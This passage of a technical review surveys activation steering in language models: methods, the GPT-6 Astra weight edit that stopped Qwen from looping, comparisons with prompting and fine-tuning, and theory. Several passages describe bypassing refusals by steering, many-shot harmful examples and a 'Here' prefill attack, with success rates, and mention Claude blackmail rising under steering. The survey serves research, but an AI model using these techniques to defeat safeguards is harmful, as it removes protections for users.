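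*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different way to choose which heads or layers to steer. For each one, it trains a small network that compresses activations into entries from a learned codebook and separates the part relevant to the behaviour from the rest. A head scores well if its compressed codes distinguish truthful responses from untruthful ones, and the score determines whether and how strongly to steer it. The method was tested on eight Llama and Qwen models and nine datasets. On truthfulness, it beat ITI by 20% on average and by 81.5% at best. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain over an ITI score of 50 would be 60. The chosen heads also worked for truthfulness in other domains without being selected again. But a comparison with ITI can't show whether instructing the model to answer truthfully would have worked as well.

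Language models also tend to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, some dogs are pets, but this doesn't follow from "all dogs are animals" and "some animals are pets". Valentino, Kim and Dalal (2026), in *Mitigating content effects on reasoning in language models through fine-grained activation steering*, tried to correct this bias on syllogisms that separate validity from plausibility. Steering at a fixed strength shifted the bias smoothly but did not remove it in every model. For the models where it remained, they set the steering separately for each input by looking up the most similar stored examples, a method they call K-CAST. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, with few side effects on multilingual text and some transfer to other reasoning tasks.

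One plausible reason a constant vector falls short here is that it would correct one error and worsen the other. A model that rejects a valid argument with an absurd conclusion needs a push toward "valid", while one that accepts the argument about dogs needs a push toward "invalid".

### Keeping the Assistant in character

Two projects at Anthropic applied steering to a model's character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues start with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts. The trait's vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. Subtracting this vector from the activations of two small open models at run time reduced the trait but also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge.

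The researchers had more success steering during training. Some fine-tuning data makes a model more sycophantic as a side effect. To limit this, they added the sycophancy vector while training on such data. Training changes the weights only as far as needed to fit the data, so if fitting the data requires a shift of 3 units toward sycophancy and the vector already supplies them, the weights need to change little in that direction. When the researchers then removed the vector, the model had acquired less of the trait and kept more of its general ability.

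*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) deals with drift during a conversation. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and found that the main axis of variation in the activations ran from the usual helpful Assistant to more theatrical or mystical characters. Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature tended to drift away from it. To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for how far an activation extends along the Assistant direction v, which has length one:

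h becomes h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

If τ is 5, the edit adds 2 units to an activation of 3 and leaves an activation of 8 unchanged. An ordinary steering vector would have added the same amount at every token, including the many where nothing was wrong. The edit roughly halved harmful responses to jailbreaks that give the model a persona, and scores on ability tests hardly changed.

### How Astra stopped a small model from looping

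The most discussed repair of 2026 was a direct edit to a model's weights, which did not look like steering at first. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by changing its weights without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, tripled. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues presented these results as evidence that leading models can "natively" read and write the weights of neural networks.

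Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the report combines different techniques. Astra read raw numbers directly in some experiments, but only on tiny networks. To repair Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer would.

The fault was that Qwen repeated the same few lines on 93% of the problems until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through Astra's logs to see how it stopped this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, which gave a direction u for looping. So far, this is the standard way to make a steering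 vector.

Astra then put the correction into the weights. An MLP adds a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … to the residual stream, each neuron's activation times its output vector. For 64 neurons in each of two layers, Astra changed the output vector:

w becomes w − α(u·w)u

With u at length one, u·w is how far the neuron pushes toward looping when it is active. Adding up the changes over the edited neurons, the MLP's output shifts by:

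−α [a₁(u·w₁) + a₂(u·w₂) + …] u

The bracket is a single number, the total push toward looping that the edited neurons produce at that token. Astra used α = 6, so if the neurons push by 0.5, the edit adds −3 along u and the net push becomes −2.5. If the neurons are inactive, the edit adds nothing.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore classify the edit as context-dependent steering, which moves activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. Astra's formula fits this description exactly. A list of numbers, which they call a sensing vector, determines the amount. Astra's formula fixes this vector in advance, and they found that training the vector while keeping the same direction improved the result further.

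Astra's trials on practice problems also give some evidence that the MLPs' output along u in the two layers contributes to the looping. Setting α to 1 for all the neurons in those layers removes that output, and this alone raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, compared with 12.5% for a random direction. Reversing the output raised accuracy further, to 48% at α = 3 and to 55% with the final choice of 64 neurons per layer at α = 6. These further gains are weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does, because reversal puts values into the residual stream that the model would not have produced itself.

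Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation. He labelled tokens as looping or productive and looked for the smallest set of changes that moves looping tokens away from u while barely moving productive ones. Changing eight neurons per layer was enough to match Astra's edit. With Astra's direction, this version scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and 69.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a direction computed from Qwen's own output, it scored 47.8% and 65.4%. Wang and colleagues report that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than real output. In Barry's test the advantage was modest and disappeared on IFEval, so choosing the changes carefully may make up for a less precise direction.

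*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compared steering with ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusted between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights, using correct answers that Qwen had written. Fifty examples were enough, and training took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor. In each of the first three layers, the adjustments concentrated on one channel whose value hardly changes from token to token. A weight multiplied by a nearly constant input contributes a nearly constant vector, so this training was also a form of steering that did not depend on context. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the trained model's accuracy.

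These are the main MATH-500 scores with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They come from separate runs, so gaps of a few points between studies mean little.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | Source | Work needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking mode on | 7.9% | Takehi and colleagues | none |
| Astra's edit | 48.1% | Takehi and colleagues | about 10 hours |
| Astra's edit, run again | 52.1% | Syed | none beyond Astra's |
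| Gradient-trained edit | 45.6–45.7% | Syed | minutes of training |
| Astra's edit plus the trained edit at half strength | 62.2% | Syed | both of the above |
| Unedited, thinking mode off | 44–52% | Novaknown | one setting |

The last row shows the untouched model with its long reasoning mode on, which Qwen's makers ship turned off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, in an independent re-run, the untouched model did about as well with this mode on as Astra's version. The sixfold gain therefore appears only in comparison with the default setting, in which the model barely functions. Syed's combined edit is the only version in the table that clearly does better than turning the reasoning mode on, and it needs half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit finished with the right answer on 39.5% of problems,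 compared with 6.7% for Astra's.

On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues' explanation, which Barry reports, is that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not add an ability the model lacked.

### Prompting and training on the same tasks

Most steering papers compare a new vector with the unsteered model or an older vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept in its response. A language model then gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a vector that adds the concept but makes the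 text unreadable scores zero.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with differences of means did much worse, and sparse autoencoders did worse still, despite their heavy training. ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by gradient descent, was the only competitive steering method. But the benchmark favors prompting because it tests behaviors that are easy to request in words, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Writing an instruction that stops a small model from looping is much harder.

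Steering's advantage has faded on stronger models even for truthfulness, the use that made it well known. A Google DeepMind team found that optimised steering vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA with the second version of Gemini 1.5.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, report better results for steering. Their method needs only a set of labelled questions. It collects the questions the model gets wrong and subtracts the average activation for the model's wrong answers from the average for the correct answers. It then searches for the best layer and strength at which to steer. Across three open models of about 8 billion parameters, steering raised scores by 10.1 percentage points on tests of social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement and 34.8 on a pair of tests covering truthfulness and sycophancy. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as law-school admission questions,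 it raised one model's scores by 3 to 7 points but hardly helped the other two.

Cui and Chen also compared steering with fine-tuning and tested it on top of prompting. On TruthfulQA, steering raised the accuracy of another model, Vicuna-7B, by 22 points on average, against 9 for fine-tuning, and steering the fine-tuned version did no better than steering the original. This is striking for a vector that takes under two minutes to build, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and one existing fine-tune, and a better training run might have closed the gap. In the prompting test, they gave the models ten worked examples drawn from the models' own mistakes. Adding steering gained a further 2.9 points on bias, 3.4 on morality and 17.0 on truthfulness and sycophancy. This shows that steering can add to a prompt of examples, but not that it beats a prompt, and a plain instruction might have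 captured part of the gain.

A prompt, like a steering vector, can affect a model's output only through its activations. But a prompt changes them by different amounts at different tokens, while an ordinary steering vector adds the same thing at every token. This difference may partly explain why prompts outperform vectors. *Steer Like the LLM*, a 2026 conference paper, builds on it with a method that records how a prompt shifts the activations and trains a steering model to imitate the shift, with a separate strength for each position.

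Similarly, a fixed steering vector can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning only if that effect is nearly the same for every input. If training changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, the matrix's output changes by ΔW·a, where a is its current input. This change was nearly constant for Syed's looping fix, but it probably varies with the input in most useful training. An edit that depends on the activation can come much closer to reproducing fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small changes, edits to activations and edits to weights are equivalent under certain conditions, and uses this result to derive where to intervene. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Sprocket Lab, 2025) notes that ReFT, a family of trained activation edits, can match LoRA, a standard low-cost form of fine-tuning, with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

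Another rival works on weights with the logic of a steering vector. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, also from 2026, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other:

direction = (weights trained for the behaviour) − (weights trained against it)

Adding or removing this direction changed traits such as sycophancy, and the changes often carried over to new situations better than those produced by activation steering. The method requires two small training runs.

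### Why a trained vector can beat an average

A difference of means and a trained vector can both be a single list of numbers added at one layer, but researchers choose the numbers differently. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) says that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and do less harm to the quality of the text, citing his companion study *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* among others. His own training objective favours vectors that make the desired responses more likely and penalises shifts in the model's output probabilities that are larger than necessary.

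In the toy model, with the unused number for French text included, w = (1, −2, 0). Suppose the examples with a warning sign were mostly in French, and the difference of means is (0, 1, 3). Adding this vector lowers the score for "act" by 2, as intended. But most of its length comes from the third number, which doesn't affect this decision and, in a real model, might switch the reply to French. The difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not the decision depends on it. Training the vector by gradient descent would never change its third number, because that number has no effect on the output.

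Something like this probably happens in real models, since a small part of Gurnee and colleagues' averaged concept vectors did most of the work.

The toy model also shows the drawback of training a steering vector. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite w, along (−1, 2, 0), which raises risk and reduces urgency together. As long as the model declines, training does not favour pure caution over a mixture of caution and indifference. A vector trained this way can therefore be a better remedy than a difference of means but a worse guide to what the model represents. In an extreme example from Hewitt, a single trained vector steers for four unrelated tasks depending only on how strongly it is added, so no single concept could be its meaning.

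Training does not always produce a better edit. Astra's looping direction was a difference of means from eight short texts, and the edit built on it outscored Syed's trained edit with a full token budget. A good set of contrasting examples can remove most of the irrelevant differences before averaging.

### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Developers can also use research on representations to change how they train a model, instead of editing its representations at run time. The Jacobian-lens swaps showed that Claude reasons with many of the directions that lead it to say something later. This suggests that training a model to say something later can change how it reasons now. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

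Researchers interrupted a model in contexts where ethical principles were relevant, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond by stating those principles. They did not train it on how to behave without the interruption, but it still behaved measurably better in the original, uninterrupted contexts. After training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space in those contexts, and ablating their representations largely reversed the improvement.

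Training probably works here through attention. When the model writes its reflection, it draws on activations at earlier tokens, so training can make the reflection more likely by changing what the model computes at those tokens. The model does the same computation when it isn't interrupted.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than most steering results, because the representations arise on their own in the trained model. Ablating them removes most of the benefit, which suggests that the good behaviour ordinarily depends on them. This inference depends on how the same ablation affects the model before training, because if deleting "honest" and "ethical" makes any model behave worse, part of the reversal is unrelated to the training. For a developer deciding whether to adopt the method, the relevant comparison is with the same amount of direct training on good behaviour.

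### When an edit at run time is worth having

Steering takes very little computation or storage once someone has found the vector. *On representation steering* calculates that adding a vector to a typical model with 7 billion parameters increases computation by about 0.0002%. Cui and Chen put the storage at under 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a small fine-tuned add-on. A company could keep thousands of vectors and switch them on for particular users or requests, which would be awkward with thousands of retrained models. A vector also takes up no room in the prompt, and users can't get the model to repeat it, as they often can with hidden instructions.

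Steering has its clearest advantage over prompting when a fault comes and goes within a response and the model can't correct it on request. Looping and persona drift are both faults of this kind, and the best edits for them act mainly when the activations show that something is going wrong. The AxBench results favour prompting for anything the model can simply be asked to do. Someone who uses a model only through a company's interface usually can't steer it, because steering requires access to the activations.

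Retraining makes more sense than steering when every user needs the change all the time, or when the right response depends on a lot of context. The two methods overlap, because developers can write some steering edits permanently into the weights, as Astra did. Steering has no advantage where the model lacks the necessary ability, as with Gemma's mathematics and most of Cui and Chen's reasoning tests.

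Steering takes little compute to run, but finding the edit also takes time. Astra spent about ten hours on its edit, eight of them choosing which neurons to change and by how much. Every method in this section needs labelled examples or tuning for layer and strength. Trying a different prompt or setting takes minutes, so it makes sense to measure that first, on the same held-out tasks.

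## What adding a vector does inside the network

To predict whether an edit will work on a new input, a developer needs to know how the later layers respond to the added vector. People usually expect that a larger multiple of the "calm" vector will produce more calm, and that adding the "calm" and "honest" vectors together will produce both calm and honesty.

### The linear representation hypothesis

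In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah explains that an earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had mixed two claims. One is that each concept has a single direction in activation space. The other is that concepts behave as vectors do when the model combines or strengthens them, and Olah considers this one much more important. Hewitt quotes its two parts:

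- Composition as addition: the model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: the model represents a stronger presence of a concept by a longer vector in the same direction.

Steering relies on both. Olah writes that without them, researchers would be "back to the drawing board" on questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights.

The single-direction claim fails for some concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that models arrange certain concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle, and that moving an activation around the circle changes the output predictably. Adding a fixed vector cannot move every day on the circle forward by one. If the seven days are equally spaced, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday moves Thursday slightly back toward Wednesday.

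Addition and scaling can fail too, because the layers above the edit are not linear. Let x and y be how far an activation extends along two perpendicular directions, and suppose the next layer has three neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative:

A = max(0, x − y)  B = max(0, y − x)  C = max(0, x + y − 1)

Say that A makes the model write in French, B makes it write verse and C makes it refuse. Starting from x = y = 0, steering gives:

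| Vector added | A (French) | B (verse) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit along x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 unit along y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both of these | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 units along x | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the French and verse vectors together produces a refusal instead of French or verse. Doubling the French vector produces more French, but also a refusal. Three neurons are enough to produce these effects, and a real model has many thousands in every layer.

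### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt showed in November 2026 that ordinary language models can behave this way on ordinary steering tasks. He first trained one direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that adding v at each strength steers for a different task and none of the others. One of the tasks was to make responses negative in tone. Scaling a vector can therefore change which task it steers for, not just the intensity of its effect. He then trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task, so adding vectors doesn't always combine their effects.

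A defender of the hypothesis can object that these vectors are unnatural. They were trained by gradient descent to have exactly these effects, so perhaps they show what training a vector can make a network do and very little about how the network represents concepts. Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse-autoencoder feature more natural, since an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes his examples.

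The toy model showed that a method can steer better without being a better guide to what the model represents. His challenge is harder to dismiss. A direction could be defined as natural if activations on real inputs vary along it over the range that the edit covers. A difference of means is more likely to pass that test, because both averages come from real activations. But a vector can break the scaling rule even if nobody trained it to do so. Weak and strong steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview had opposite effects.

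The counterexamples count against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which all of a model's features are linear, but not against the weak version, in which only some are. Smith (2024) draws this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but advises researchers not to assume it of any particular direction and to put their effort into strong evaluations.

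*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested steering vectors from four standard methods, for 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a vector encodes its concept, breaking it down into sparse-autoencoder features should turn up the features for that concept. Those features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors might still contain the concepts, because the autoencoder may have split them up or mislabelled them. Even so, a vector's name and its effect on the output are poor evidence of what it encodes.

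### When concepts overlap

Even if every concept had its own direction and the directions added up properly, steering one concept could still affect others unevenly. A space with d dimensions holds at most d perpendicular directions, and models presumably represent far more concepts than that. If the directions for "formal" and "legal" have length one and a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit of "formal" also raises the reading for "legal" by 0.3.

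Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a theory on this overlap in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each input, they consider the straight path from the current activation to one that fluently expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples never points exactly along that path. The sideways part of the vector helps if the target concept contributes more to it than all other concepts combined. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the target.

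They prove that researchers can estimate the size of the sideways part but can't tell from the same information whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between two activations. So even if two vectors are equally well aligned with the target, one can succeed on an input where the other fails. Experiments on 100 concepts were consistent with this theory. If it is right, a cleaner set of examples would not remove all the variation between prompts.

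### What happens as the strength grows

People choose the steering strength mostly by trial and error. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer the first theoretical analysis of how strength matters. They study a simplified model with no layers between the steered vector and the token scores. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

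In this model, steering affects each token z through a single number:

M(z) = (average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z after contexts without it)

Adding α times the vector raises the score of z by αM(z), up to a constant shared by all tokens. The new probability is therefore:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p e^(αM) over all tokens)

Take three tokens with made-up starting probabilities, and steer toward joy. Let M be 0 for "the", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic".

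| Strength α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The probability of "happy" rises, peaks at a strength of about 1.7 and then falls. A token's probability rises with strength as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by the steered model's current probabilities. Raising the strength also raises that average, which eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The total probability of the concept's tokens, in the last column, follows an S-shaped curve.

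The strength at which "happy" peaks depends on the prompt. If "ecstatic" had started at 0.1% and "happy" at 9.9%, "happy" would have peaked at a strength of about 2.5. Competition from a more extreme response may also explain why blackmail rose and then fell as researchers added more of the "angry" vector to Claude.

The third quantity is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next in ordinary text. Near zero strength, steering changes it by approximately:

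½ α² × (average variance of M over the tokens the model would predict)

This can't be negative, so in the theory steering always makes the model worse at predicting text. But this harm grows with the square of the steering strength, while the concept's probability at first grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Halving a small steering strength therefore loses about half of the benefit but avoids about three-quarters of the harm. The result assumes that the model already fits its training text perfectly, so any change must make its predictions worse. It doesn't rule out repairs like the one that stopped Qwen from looping, because a model can get better at finishing maths problems while getting slightly worse at predicting web pages.

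Real transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it and again before computing the final scores. At very large strengths, the added vector is so much larger than the rest of the stream that only its direction remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt.

They tested the predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, mostly steering at a middle layer. The bumps appeared consistently, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths. At a strength of 200, steering for "evil" left words such as "murderous" and "deadly" among the most likely next tokens. The S-curve for concepts was less reliable, because at some strengths the most likely token was a dash or a full stop and the text degenerated. The theory was also worse at predicting which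 tokens would become most likely. When steering at middle layers, these tokens generally did not have the most extreme M, although the theory predicts that they should. This may be because the later layers, which the theory leaves out, transform the vector before it reaches the output.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these two effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. For an activation h and a steering direction s of length one, they measure the length r = ‖h‖ and the cosine c = (h·s)/r, which is 0 when h and s are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

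The same steering strength can turn two activations of different lengths by very different amounts. Adding 10 units of s to an activation of length 10 at right angles to it raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71 and the length to 14.1. Adding them to an activation of length 40 at right angles to s raises the cosine only to 0.24. Strengths are easier to compare when given as a fraction of activation length. By this measure, the strength of 0.05 that moved Claude's blackmail rate turns an activation at right angles to the vector by about 3 degrees, and the strength of 0.5 in the preference test turns it by about 27 degrees.

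To find out which component carries the concept, Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of the activation did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length performed close to chance. So the direction carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

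They then steered with the two components set separately:

h becomes βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to s, γ is the cosine with s after the edit, and β multiplies the original length. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β tested. At high strength, a slightly longer activation therefore did better than one whose length was kept fixed, as several recent rotation methods do to protect fluency.

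Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room. If h starts at right angles to s, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 with s without lengthening it shrinks its other components to 71% of their former size. Another possible explanation is that a longer activation dampens the later layers' reaction to an unusual input. In a model that rescales before each layer, the next layer receives the same input whatever β is, so the extra length can't change what that layer computes, but it does make the layer's output smaller relative to the activation it is added to.

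In one of the study's comparisons, however, the researchers used ordinary steering, adding the same vector at every token, and restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Length mattered most when they forced every token to the same large angle.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always produces an activation that the model would never compute by itself. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so prompts can produce only isolated points in a continuous space. With probability one, a steered activation is not one of these points.

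Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. This distance is an analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of producing. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property. The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two examples on each side. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

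The proof assumes smooth activation functions inside the MLPs and exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. More importantly, it concerns only exact matches. A steering vector a billion times shorter would also move the activation off every reachable point, but nobody would expect it to matter. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish small changes from severe distortions, and how close steered activations come to natural ones remains an open question.

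Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three small models, it recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered. The tokens with the closest activations usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered response.

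In a second test, the researchers tried to imitate steering with longer prompts. They showed Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered, followed by a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does when researchers subtract the refusal direction. But its activations had moved further from the steered ones. Prompting and steering produced the same behaviour through different internal changes, so an edit that makes a model comply doesn't show how prompts make it comply.

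Testing a model's safety by steering alone can badly overestimate the danger from users who can only type. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the response to begin with "Here". On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%. On a version trained to resist manipulation of its activations, the attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91% of the time.

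Every edit creates an artificial state, but steering can still be evidence about ordinary behaviour, provided the model responds to that state much as it would to a nearby natural one. This is more plausible for an edit that turns an activation by 3 degrees than for one that turns it by 45. The same reasoning probably applies to most swaps and ablations.

### Different vectors, the same circuit

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that different steering vectors for refusal work in similar ways. If steering worked mainly by pushing the model into strange states, the vectors might be expected to work in different ways. They traced the effect of steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to look for a circuit, a subset of the connections between attention layers, MLPs and the output that accounts for a behaviour.

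They ran each model with and without the vector on the same text. For every connection above the steered layer, they estimated how much switching it from its unsteered to its steered value would push the next token toward the steered response, and averaged this over whole responses. They then kept the most important connections and set the rest to their unsteered values. With m for the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, they scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

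faithfulness = (m with only the circuit steered − m with nothing steered) / (m with everything steered − m with nothing steered)

A circuit containing between 8% and 11% of the connections was enough for a faithfulness of 0.85. Steering only the connections outside the circuit had almost no effect.

On Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared a difference-of-means vector with two kinds of trained vector. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet about 90% of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. The circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1.

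The toy model shows how this can happen. Its difference of means (0, 1, 3) and its trained direction (−1, 2, 0) have a cosine of only 0.28, but both lower the score for "act" because both contain some risk. The 3 in the first vector is padding, and refusal vectors seem to contain a lot of padding too. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect, and the numbers that mattered overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

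They also examined what steering does to attention. Each attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. Holding all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average, while holding the values fixed reduced it by 64%. So refusal steering mostly changes what the heads copy and hardly changes which tokens they read from. The vector's direct contribution to a head's output always points in the same direction, whatever the prompt.

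A vector can also be easier to interpret after it passes through a head. When the researchers converted one of the trained vectors for Gemma directly into words, they got fragments of web text. They got "forbidding", "never" and "safety" when they converted the same vector after individual heads had transformed it. This might help explain Shukla's result, since a vector could lack the features for its concept at the layer where researchers add it and still cause later layers to produce them.

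### Consequences for the causal argument

There is now stronger evidence that changing a representation changes behaviour in the intended way. When a single concept is steered at moderate strength, the response follows a regular curve, and when refusal is steered, the effect passes through a small part of the network. General damage to the network wouldn't produce either pattern.

The case for inferring ordinary behaviour from steering results is now weaker. Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a vector, but Hewitt's examples show that we can't safely infer the vector's meaning from that response, and the many-example prompts show that a model can reach the same behaviour by another route. The circuit study partly makes up for this, because it would be odd for three different vectors to converge on one pathway if the model didn't use that pathway without steering. However,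 Cheng and colleagues mapped how steering spreads for only one concept, at one layer in each model, and only on prompts where steering had worked. A direct test would be to take harmful requests that an unsteered model refuses, disable the same connections, and count how many it still refuses.

A single fixed setting now seems less likely to work on every input. The strength at which a response peaks depends on the probabilities the prompt started with, the angle by which the vector turns an activation depends on that activation's length, and overlapping concepts can help on one input and interfere on another. Setting the angle separately for each token removes only the variation caused by activation length.

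## How often steering works across prompts, behaviours and models

Steering papers usually report an average across prompts, such as how far a vector raised a score. An average can hide failures if a fixed edit affects prompts differently, as the theory predicts. The table below shows invented effects of two vectors on five prompts. Each number is the change in the score for the wanted answer over the unwanted one.

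| Prompt (invented) | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +4 |
| 2 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the score starts at −0.5 on every prompt, so the model slightly favours the unwanted answer. Vector A corrects all five answers. Vector B corrects the first two, leaves the next two unchanged and makes the last one worse. If the score starts at +0.5 instead, every answer is already right, and vector B creates an error on prompt 5. But from a start of −2, vector B still corrects two answers, while vector A corrects none. A developer therefore can't choose between the vectors from the average alone.

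### A third of the inputs moved the wrong way

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the reliability of steering depended heavily on the behaviour, that some behaviours hardly responded to it, and that vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed. *Steering off course*, a 2025 conference paper by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, found that results also vary between models and between steering methods.

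Braun measured how often steering backfires on individual inputs. He used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, with 500 held-out questions per set. Measured as in the table above, the effect was negative on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and a vector with no consistent effect would produce 50%. A third is a poor result for vectors that work on average, but it is not a failure rate, because a shift of −0.01 counts as much as a shift of −3 and many negative shifts leave the answer unchanged.

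Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples, and no kind was clearly better than the rest. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the seven kinds mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Their results differed much more on individual questions, and some kinds tended to work best on the questions where others worked worst. Whether a behaviour responds to steering therefore seems to depend mainly on how the model represents it, while which questions go wrong also depends on the vector. A developer who rebuilds a vector can't assume that it will fail on the same questions as before.

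### Predictions from the training examples

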